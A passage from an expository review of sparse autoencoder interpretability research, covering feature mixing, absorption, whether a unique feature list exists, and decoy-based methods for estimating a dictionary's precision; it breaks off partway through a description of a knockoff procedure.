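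This shows that superposition alone doesn't make recovery impossible. The guarantee doesn't extend to language models, whose activations may not meet the conditions. Chen and colleagues developed a practical variant, Group Bias Adaptation, and tried it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It reconstructed activations well and learned more consistent features across training runs than TopK, but without a true feature list, the researchers could not check whether those features were real.

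*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses whether such failures come from training or from the sparse-reconstruction objective itself. It assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of examples can't be responsible. Even then, the objective can favour directions that merge or split the true features, because these directions help with reconstruction.

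The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its firing pattern, since neither generally implies the other. Cui and colleagues' three-feature example fits this distinction, because the directions are right but feature 3's latent fails to fire. The two coincide under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the inputs on which a latent would fire. An encoder with a single ReLU step can add a further error if it can't represent the correct firing rule.

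All of these results assume that the data is made of sparse features, or nearly so. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) avoids that assumption and derives constraints that an optimal dictionary must satisfy on any data. This approach suits language models better, since nobody knows how their activations arise, but it doesn't posit any true features for the dictionary to recover.

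### Mixed latents without superposition

SAEs can learn the wrong directions even when the true ones don't overlap. One cause is feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents, as in SynthSAEBench, mixes correlated features.

A small example shows why. Suppose that "dog" and "lead" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and that an SAE has a single latent, which fires exactly when "dog" is present. The direction that minimises the error is

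$$d = f_{\text{dog}} + \big[P(\text{lead}\mid\text{dog}) - P(\text{lead}\mid\text{no dog})\big]\, f_{\text{lead}}.$$

If leads appear in 60% of the texts with dogs and 10% of those without, the latent contains half a unit of "lead". If dogs appear in a fifth of texts, including this half unit removes a quarter of the error that a pure "dog" latent would leave. The "lead" component would be zero if the features were independent and negative if they tended to exclude each other. Shi and colleagues report that hedging is stronger in narrower dictionaries.

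Setting L0 too low has a similar effect even when there are enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two present at a time. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature they were correlated with. When they reversed the correlations, those latents picked up a negative component instead.

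This SAE started from the right answer, so training can't simply have failed to find it. The wrong answer had a lower loss. A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 5, all its latents mixed several features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Choosing between these two dictionaries by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures.

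To look for the right L0 on real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly an SAE's directions line up with arbitrary activations. A latent for one rare feature should have almost no projection on most inputs, while a latent that mixes several features will have a larger one. They ranked all the projections from largest to smallest and used the one at a rank far above any plausible L0 as the score. In the 50-feature experiment, this score was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

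They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so mixed latents may be common for a reason largely unrelated to superposition.

The evidence for any exact L0 is weaker. On one layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents purer and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits every latent. Overlap between features also complicates the score, because a latent for a single feature will have some projection on inputs that contain neighbouring features. This can't happen with perpendicular features, which the experiments that confirmed the method used.

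Other failures can also occur without overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them.

### Separating the causes

No single experiment isolates every cause, but comparing experiments rules some of them out:

| Experiment | Overlap | Very rare features | Too few latents | Correlated features | Wrong L0 | Result |
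|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Yes | No | No | No | No | TopK finds 99.9%, the others almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | TopK finds 43%, the others 7–9% |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, 50 features, L0 of 11 | No | No | No | Yes | No | All features correct |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, 50 features, L0 of 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | All latents mixed |
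| SynthSAEBench | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Varied | Best standard SAE has an F1 of 0.88 |

A wrong L0 can ruin a dictionary even when the features don't overlap. Rarity accounts for the fall in TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, since the number of features, their overlap and the average number present stayed the same. When all features were equally frequent, neither rarity, correlation, the number of latents nor L0 can explain why BatchTopK failed, leaving overlap and training as the remaining explanations.

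Those two causes probably work together. A BatchTopK SAE learned all 50 perpendicular features in *Sparse but Wrong* but only 3 of the 3,200 overlapping ones. This suggests that overlap contributed to its failure, although the second task also had 64 times as many features. TopK's success shows that training matters too. It would be useful to start a BatchTopK SAE at the true directions on Korznikov and colleagues' data. If it stayed there, the problem would be that training doesn't find the solution. If it drifted away, the problem would be the loss.

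*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* also leaves the cause of poor recovery open. Its SAEs reconstructed 256 features well, but only a small minority of those features had a closely matching latent. The SAEs hadn't simply merged the features in pairs, as a theory for two features would suggest. Possible reasons include the encoder, the larger number of features, limited data and the training path, but the experiment doesn't show which of these apply.

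### Why low recall does not settle precision

Suppose that superposition did explain every missed feature in these experiments. That would still leave the precision of an SAE on a real model unknown. If each feature found has one matching latent, then

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall}\times\frac{\text{number of true features}}{\text{number of latents}}.$$

The number of true features in a real model is unknown. Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B SAEs each have 73,728 latents. If recall were 7%, precision would be about 9% with 100,000 true features in the model and about 95% with a million.

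Precision also depends on why recall is poor. An SAE that misses rare features may still represent the common ones accurately, and if it has few latents to spare, its precision could be high. An L0 that is too low is worse for precision because it can distort every latent, including those for common features. Whether a distorted latent counts as false depends on the matching rule. The "dog" latent above, with half a unit of "lead" mixed in, has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true "dog" direction, so it would pass Korznikov and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 but narrowly fail a threshold of 0.90. A dictionary full of such latents could therefore have a precision of 100% or 0%.

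## Whether a model has one true feature list

Every calculation of precision so far has assumed that a list of true features exists to compare the dictionary with. If two different lists fit a model's activations equally well, a dictionary could have a precision of 100% against one and 50% against the other, and both figures would be correct. Some researchers argue that the list is unique under conditions a language model might roughly meet. Others think several lists are equally good, or that researchers should ask only whether a dictionary is useful.

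### When sparse data has only one dictionary

If any number of features could be active at once, many dictionaries would rebuild the same activations. Sparsity rules most of them out. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered data of the form $y = Aa$, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are feature directions in $n$ dimensions and at most $k$ of the strengths in $a$ are non-zero. They proved that no other dictionary fits the data, apart from reordering and rescaling its directions, if three conditions hold:

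- Different sparse combinations give different activations. That is, if $Aa_1 = Aa_2$ and both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have at most $k$ non-zero entries, then $a_1 = a_2$. This is the spark condition.
- The data covers every possible set of $k$ features. With random strengths, $k+1$ samples of each set are enough.
- The rival dictionary also has $m$ directions, uses at most $k$ of them on each sample and rebuilds every sample exactly.

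In the simplest case, $k=1$, every activation lies on one of $m$ lines through the origin, and a dictionary that uses one direction per activation needs a direction along each line. With $k=2$, the activations lie on planes, one for each pair of features. The "dog" direction is the line where the "dog and red" plane meets the "dog and large" plane. The proof for larger $k$ is much harder, but it also uses the spaces that sets of features span.

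The spark condition is plausible for a language model. Directions in general position satisfy it whenever $2k \le n$. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so this would allow 1,152 features to be active at once. But pairs of features that point in opposite directions violate the condition, as in Cui and colleagues' example, where the activation contained only the difference between two features.

Coverage is much less plausible. For Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features, with about 20 present at a time, $k+1$ samples of every set would require about $10^{53}$ activations. Their TopK SAE found nearly all the features with vastly fewer, so this much data is sufficient but not necessary. A bigger obstacle is that some combinations never occur in language; for example, no text mentions a dog without mentioning an animal.

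SAEs also always leave some reconstruction error, and a dense component or a curved feature would prevent a perfect fit. Researchers don't know $m$ or $k$ for a language model either.

In *Dictionary Identification* (2009), Gribonval and Schnass needed far less data and allowed some samples that aren't sparse. They showed that with roughly $m \log m$ samples, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of an L1 penalty, though there may be other minima elsewhere. Their result for random data covers only dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, so it excludes superposition. According to *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015), work from 2011 extended the analysis to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

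*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the strongest case for a single list, with a theorem that allows the alternative dictionary to differ in size. If activations are sums of at most $K$ features, then by this theorem no dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer than $K$ directions per input. A dictionary with fewer directions in total than there are features must use at least $2K$ on some inputs. The theorem again assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs, and also that the strengths within each set vary freely.

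### Two dictionaries for animals and dogs

Suppose strengths don't vary, and let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "dog". A text about a cat has the activation $u$, and a text about a dog has $u+v$. The dictionaries $\{u, v\}$ and $\{u, u+v\}$ both rebuild every activation exactly. For a text about a dog, the first uses two latents and the second uses one.

The direction $u+v$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both $u$ and $v$, so at a threshold of 0.8 it matches neither. The second dictionary therefore has a precision of 50% if the true list is $\{u,v\}$ and 100% if the true list is $\{u,u+v\}$, and we can't tell from the activations which list is true.

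An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation from *A is for Absorption*, which introduced the term "absorption" for this problem. It considers a range of dictionaries between these two, indexed by a number $\delta$ from 0 to 1. All of them reconstruct perfectly, and the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{\text{dog}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of texts about dogs and about other animals. The penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "animal" latent is silent on dogs and the "dog" latent has absorbed its direction. The calculation lets directions have any length. If they must have length one, as in most SAEs, the penalty on a dog falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still wins.

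Absorption also happens in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81, but didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Removing this second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when spelling the word, but the effect disappeared if the researchers first subtracted the part of the latent that pointed along the first-letter direction. The average absorption rate reached about 35% in some SAEs, though this figure depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

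If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" vary independently, the tie between the two dictionaries breaks. A dog text with strengths $a$ and $b$ has the activation

$$au + bv = (a-b)\,u + b\,(u+v).$$

The second dictionary now needs both latents unless $a$ equals $b$, so it no longer saves anything. When $b$ is larger than $a$, the second dictionary would also need a negative value, which most SAEs don't allow. Whether a model has one list may therefore depend partly on whether activations for dogs lie along a single line or spread over a plane, which researchers could try to measure.

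Even with varying strengths, the directions aren't fully determined. Because "dog" never appears without "animal", we can also write

$$au + bv = (a+\lambda b)\,u + b\,(v-\lambda u)$$

for any positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the dictionary is $\{u, v-u\}$. Its latents fire on exactly the same texts as those of $\{u,v\}$, but $v-u$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $v$, so precision is 50% again. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* acknowledges this ambiguity, and for parent and child features it guarantees only that an SAE recovers when they fire. A precision score based on cosines would be partly arbitrary for such features, and language probably has many of them.

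### Splitting and composition

A larger SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In one example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE. The model might represent these three cases separately, or the SAE might have split the latent only because it had more latents available.

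Makelov and colleagues showed that the second explanation is possible. According to Shi and colleagues, the experiment used points scattered around two centres in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents. An SAE's loss can therefore favour splitting features even when the data has no finer structure.

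Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size of SAE gives the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these fired on "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

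"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the latents of a large SAE could be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on their 49,152 directions. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It used about four parts per latent and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

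Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a large SAE uses one latent for "blue square" instead of two for "blue" and "square".

These results are good evidence that SAEs don't find canonical units, but GPT-2 may still have them, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. If "blue square" breaks down into "blue" and "square", the parts may be the true features and the combination an artefact of the penalty. The meta-SAE decomposed only the SAE's directions, so its results can't show whether GPT-2 itself represents Einstein as one unit or several.

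*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* interprets such combinations as "molecules" made of atomic features, and predicts that a large enough SAE with a suitable L0 will separate them into those features. The paper tests this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, an "a" latent fired on 88% to 100% of the inputs in each of four groups, which began with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, it still fired on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24% to 39% of the inputs in the other groups, which had their own latents. Those latents were mixtures, such as 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a", much like $u+v$ in the dog example. With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent again fired on at least 93% of the inputs in each group, alongside separate latents for each.

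The larger SAEs also had a higher L0. When the smaller ones had the same L0, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. This suggests that at least some absorption comes from too strict a sparsity limit rather than from a real tie between lists. On Gemma-2-2B, however, absorption increased with SAE width. Nobody has yet tested the theory on the internal activations of a language model that generates text.

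### Different runs, different features

If a model has one true feature list and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same data should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

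Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. But on average, latents found in more runs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features the model actually uses.

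Agreement depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with L1 SAEs than with TopK SAEs, and less as dictionaries grew. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in a GPT-2 SAE with only 3,072 latents had a counterpart in another run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that about 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Even when the training texts differed, 26% to 59% of latents matched. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases.

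The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, with the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
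|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but the two had almost no latents in common. Two very different dictionaries can therefore preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger samples converge as the data grows. But the theorem assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, so it can't be evidence for a unique feature list.

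Their figures may overstate the agreement. In two of their three example pairs of matching latents, both latents have the same index number. Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared one random seed, and they suspect that this explains some of the agreement others had found between its layers.

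### Why agreement does not measure precision

In *Position*, Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard test of SAEs. They point out that if a latent disappears in the next run, findings about it are hard to replicate, and researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the MCC (average similarity between paired directions) between two learned dictionaries. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language-model activations.

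They also used 16 known features in 8 dimensions to test whether runs that learn similar features also learn the true ones. During training, the similarity between runs rose along with their similarity to the true features, and TopK SAEs reached about 0.97 on both. But the SAEs had exactly the right number of latents and the right L0. Under those conditions the true dictionary is also the best solution, so runs that find it match both each other and the true features.

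With the wrong L0, runs can agree on a false dictionary. If absorption leads two SAEs to learn $\{u, u+v\}$, their PW-MCC is a perfect 1.0, but their precision against $\{u,v\}$ is 50%. Similarly, both SAEs in Marks and colleagues' synthetic experiment shared false latents. Shared starting weights can also produce agreement, since two SAEs with frozen random directions and the same seed would agree perfectly without having learned any directions.

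High precision doesn't require two SAEs to match either. Suppose a model has a million features, and two SAEs each learn a random selection of 10,000, one per latent. Both have a precision of 100%, yet only about 1% of their latents match. Real SAEs overlap more because they tend to learn the most common features first, but they could still differ in which rarer features they include.

The matching rule can also miss agreement. Suppose two runs each learn a latent that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the same true feature, and their errors are unrelated. The two latents then have a similarity of only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with each other. Both match the true feature at a threshold of 0.8, but they don't count as a shared latent because that requires a similarity of 0.7. Precision could therefore be 100% even if only 30% of latents are shared.

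Some unstable latents do seem to reflect something in the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words and had little effect on reconstruction. Their individual directions changed from run to run but covered much the same region of the activation space, just as the same positions on a map can be described using north and east or using north-east and north-west. In a synthetic test with known features, SAEs also found the region that some features occupied without finding the individual features. If real models have such regions, researchers may be able to tell which region is real but not which directions within it are.

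### Judging a dictionary by its usefulness

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and keeping whichever works best for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and to test them by intervention. These tests check whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating the feature alone produces the behaviour, and whether activating it affects anything else. Researchers can run them without a true feature list, which they would need to measure precision.

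SAEs have often done badly by this standard. Shi and colleagues review two comparisons from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and others used SAE latents to build classifiers under difficult conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average under every condition, although SAEs did better on some datasets. The second, AxBench by Wu and others, compared methods for detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. SAEs weren't competitive with prompting, fine-tuning or simple directions computed from labelled examples.

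Both comparisons start from a concept researchers can already name and label. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, which logistic regression can't do without labels. The results are a good reason not to use SAEs as classifiers, but they are weak evidence about whether the latents are real. A dictionary could contain only true features and still perform worse than a classifier that uses the whole activation.

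A latent can also be useful without being a true feature. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random directions did almost as well as trained ones on one-latent probing. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to detect a topic, but it does if a researcher goes on to claim that the model represents the topic with that latent.

Such claims can fail when the data changes. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations work equally well on the training data, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from profession. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the neuron on men who aren't doctors or doctors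 who aren't men. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This standard is stricter than usefulness on one task, but it doesn't require a unique feature list.

Researchers who adopt the usefulness view also give up claims about the whole model. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. A dictionary that is useful on a hundred tasks might still lack the one feature that matters for that check. Usefulness is not a general replacement for precision, either. A researcher can count how many latents help with a given task, but the count changes with the task, and it doesn't show whether the other latents are false or useful for something she hasn't tried.

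## Whether any test can guarantee precision

Biologists and astronomers publish long lists of findings without a complete list of true answers to check them against, and many of them estimate the error rate of their lists. Their methods could in principle estimate an error rate for an SAE's dictionary too. Each method replaces the missing feature list with an assumption, and its estimate of precision is only as reliable as that assumption. The methods are most likely to work if the model has one true feature list, so we again assume that it does.

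### Estimating precision from known true features

Suppose a researcher tests all 1,000 latents in a dictionary, for example by requiring a minimum score for their descriptions, and keeps the ones that pass. She knows that some latents are real because they match features she planted, but she doesn't know of any false ones. Machine-learning researchers call this situation positive-unlabelled learning. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give a formula for the precision of what she keeps:

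$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, r}{a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of true features among the candidates, $r$ is the test's recall (the share of true features that pass it), and $a$ is the share of all candidates that pass.

A researcher can estimate $r$, the share of true features the test accepts, from the planted features, and she can count $a$, the share of all candidates it accepts. If $r$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.4, precision is 20% when $\pi$, the share of candidates that are true features, is 0.1, and 80% when $\pi$ is 0.4. The test accepts about 36% of false candidates in the first case and 13% in the second, but without known false candidates she can't tell which case she is in.

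For an SAE, $\pi$ is the precision of the dictionary. The formula only converts the precision before the test into the precision after it, so the researcher has to supply a value for $\pi$, which is the quantity she wanted to measure.

Some algorithms estimate $\pi$ by comparing the known true examples with the unlabelled ones. In the example, $\pi$ can't be above 0.5, because then more than 40% of the candidates would pass. But the data don't set a minimum, because a smaller $\pi$ fits equally well if some false latents get the same scores as true ones. An algorithm that returns a single figure has to assume, in effect, that some range of scores contains only true features. This assumption is hard to accept for description scores, since SAEs with frozen parts score nearly as well as trained ones. Estimating $r$ also requires assuming that native features pass the test as often as planted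 ones.

Park and Walsh (2026), in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, applied the formula to a model that predicts which chemical compositions chemists can make. The known positives are compositions that chemists have already reported, while unreported ones may be impossible to make or just untried. Park and Walsh set $\pi$ to 0.081, which other researchers had estimated for a larger collection of compositions, and obtained a precision of 52.4% on a smaller one. With the same cutoff, precision would be 26% if $\pi$ were 0.04 and 78% if it were 0.12. They expect the true $\pi$ for the smaller collection to be above 0.081, which would make their precision estimate too low. They also chose the cutoff so that 8.1% of the unreported compositions passed, so $\pi$ and $a$ cancel in the formula and the reported precision equals the recall.

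Materials scientists can check such predictions later. When Park and Walsh trained their model only on materials reported up to 2018, 7 of its top 100 candidates were materials that chemists reported afterwards, compared with about 3 expected by chance. That 7% is a lower bound on the model's precision, since chemists may still make some of the others. SAE researchers can't rely on a similar record of confirmed features building up over time.

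### Planting falsehoods

A researcher can avoid having to know $\pi$ by planting falsehoods instead of truths. Suppose she mixes 1,000 decoys, which are directions she knows to be false, with the 1,000 latents and gives them all the same test. It accepts 400 latents and 60 decoys. If false latents pass no more often than decoys, then only about 60 false latents would have passed even if all 1,000 latents were false. The usual estimate of the false share adds one to the number of decoys:

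$$\frac{60+1}{400} \approx 15\%$$

Precision among the accepted latents would then be about 85%.

Without the added one, a researcher who used only a few decoys could by luck find a threshold that none of them passed and estimate a false share of zero. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measures how much the number of decoys matters. Its method, JANUS, looks for properties of test questions, such as length, that are associated with a language model's errors. The decoys are the same properties with the labels shuffled across questions, and the estimate leaves out the added one.

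In one set of simulations, Repantis and colleagues ran JANUS on 41 properties with no real connection to the errors, using 100 decoys and a target false share of 10%. It selected at least one property in 23% of runs. Since every selection was false, 23% was also its false discovery rate (FDR), the average false share over many runs. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to about 10%. With 100 decoys, requiring each pattern to recur on held-out questions reduced the rate to 8.5%.

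The method requires decoys to pass at least as often as false candidates do, and adding more decoys doesn't help if they pass less often. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 latents are false and pass 18% of the time, three times as often as the decoys. Then 126 of the 400 accepted latents are false, or about 32%, but the researcher would still report 15%.

### Decoys in proteomics

In proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, researchers have long used decoys. A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides, short pieces of protein, and records a spectrum for each one. Software then searches a database for the peptide that best matches each spectrum. Researchers add shuffled or reversed sequences to the database as decoys. If a wrong match is at least as likely to be a decoy as a real sequence, whatever its score, the method provably controls the false discovery rate (FDR).

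Researchers also check the software's reported error rate by adding "entrapment" sequences, often from a species that isn't in the sample, without marking them as traps. Suppose half the sequences in the database are traps and the software reports 1,000 peptides, including 10 traps. At least 1% of the list is false. If wrong matches are as likely to be traps as ordinary sequences, about 10 of the ordinary peptides are false too, for a total of about 2%.

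Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, found that only three of 17 published studies used entrapment correctly. Several treated a lower bound on the error rate as proof that their software worked. As *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* also explains, a lower bound can show that a program makes too many errors, but not that its error rate is acceptable.

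Wen and colleagues then tested three programs for a newer type of measurement on up to ten datasets. None consistently kept to its stated error rate. On single-cell data, at least 2.3% of one program's findings and 3.8% of another's were false, although both were set to a 1% error rate. Proteomics software still gets the error rate wrong, even though proteomics researchers have a much clearer idea of what a false peptide is than SAE researchers have of a false feature.

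### Inverted starlight

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars to look for planets, which dim a star slightly at regular intervals as they pass in front of it. Astronomers tested the final catalogue with both planted truths and planted falsehoods. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* describes how they measured its recall and precision, which astronomers call completeness and reliability.

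To measure recall, the team added artificial planet signals to the data. Its vetting program accepted 85.2% of the ones that the search software had detected. To measure precision, the team made two versions of the data without detectable planets. One turned each star's brightness record upside down, so that dips became rises. The other rearranged the years of observation, which broke up the regular spacing of the dips. Much of the instrument noise survived both changes, so any planet the program accepted was a false alarm. If $E$ is the share of these false alarms that the program rejected, then

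$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{signals rejected}}{\text{signals accepted}} \times \frac{1-E}{E},$$

where the signals are those in the real data.

*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) reports a precision of 97% overall but only about 37% for weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the group that would include a planet like Earth. The program caught 98.8% of the simulated false alarms in this group ($E$). But it rejected roughly 50 signals in the real data for every one it accepted, so missing even a small share of false alarms could fill the list with errors. The precision estimate also depended heavily on the type of simulated false alarm. It was 24% with the inverted data alone ($E$ = 98.5%) and 51% with the rearranged data alone ($E$ = 99.1%).

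*A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many planets per star have a size and orbital period within 20% of Earth's, for stars like the Sun or somewhat cooler. Correcting for precision lowered the estimate from 0.034 to 0.015, though both figures have wide margins of error.

Even this correction covers only the errors that the altered data reproduce. A pair of stars that eclipse each other can look like a planet, but inverting or rearranging the data does not measure how often such pairs are mistaken for planets. Bryson and colleagues had to estimate that risk separately.

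### What a decoy feature would be

The simplest decoy for an SAE is a random direction, which almost certainly matches no true feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions with a million true features, its cosine similarity with the nearest one would be only about 0.11. But it still overlaps slightly with every feature present, so it can respond to real properties of the text. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts held at or near random values, and some latents received descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

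If random directions pass a test nearly as often as latents do, the decoy estimate is useless. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, random directions passed slightly more often than neurons, so the estimated false share would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

A stricter test would instead make the researcher underestimate the share of false latents, because random decoys would pass it less often than false latents do. Training shapes an SAE's false latents to reconstruct activations. A latent that mixes "dog" with "lead", for example, fires on recognisable texts, so it would probably get a good description more often than a random direction would. Decoys in proteomics have a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled sequences can't account for mistaking one peptide for another with a similar spectrum.

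A researcher could instead follow the Kepler team by destroying the features in the data, then train a new SAE on what is left. For example, she could generate Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the model's activations. These vectors would contain no sparse features, so every latent would be an artefact. But an SAE trained on them would never produce mixtures like "dog plus lead", which arise only when there are real features to mix. If she randomised the model's weights instead, features of the input text might survive, and some of the supposed decoys might be real.

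*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists more ways to construct such controls, including resetting one block of the network, randomly rotating its activations and using a partly trained copy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a randomly initialised BERT, where some activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

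A standard correction removes chance correlations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on results that are far above chance but no better than those from a randomised network. It recommends testing against randomised networks but calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network.

The Kepler team knew what to destroy because a planet's signal has a known form, a dip that repeats at regular intervals. Features have no agreed form, so researchers can't be sure that a control has removed all of them and kept everything that produces false latents.

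Researchers could at least test their decoys where the answers are known. Wen and colleagues did this for entrapment, using a prepared mixture of 18 proteins, and their best estimates closely matched a direct count of the errors. On SynthSAEBench, researchers could check whether a given type of decoy passes as often as the SAE's false latents, but they would still have to assume that the same is true in a language model.

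### Knockoffs

In a third approach, each latent gets its own decoy. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same statistical relationships with the other variables but was made without looking at the outcome. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this idea to an SAE for Pythia-70M:

1. He ran the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a label for positive or negative sentiment.
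2. From the SAE's 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more sentences than latents.
3. He generated a knockoff for each of the 512.
4. He trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables and scored each latent by $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. He selected the latents with $W_j$ at or above a threshold $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

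$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

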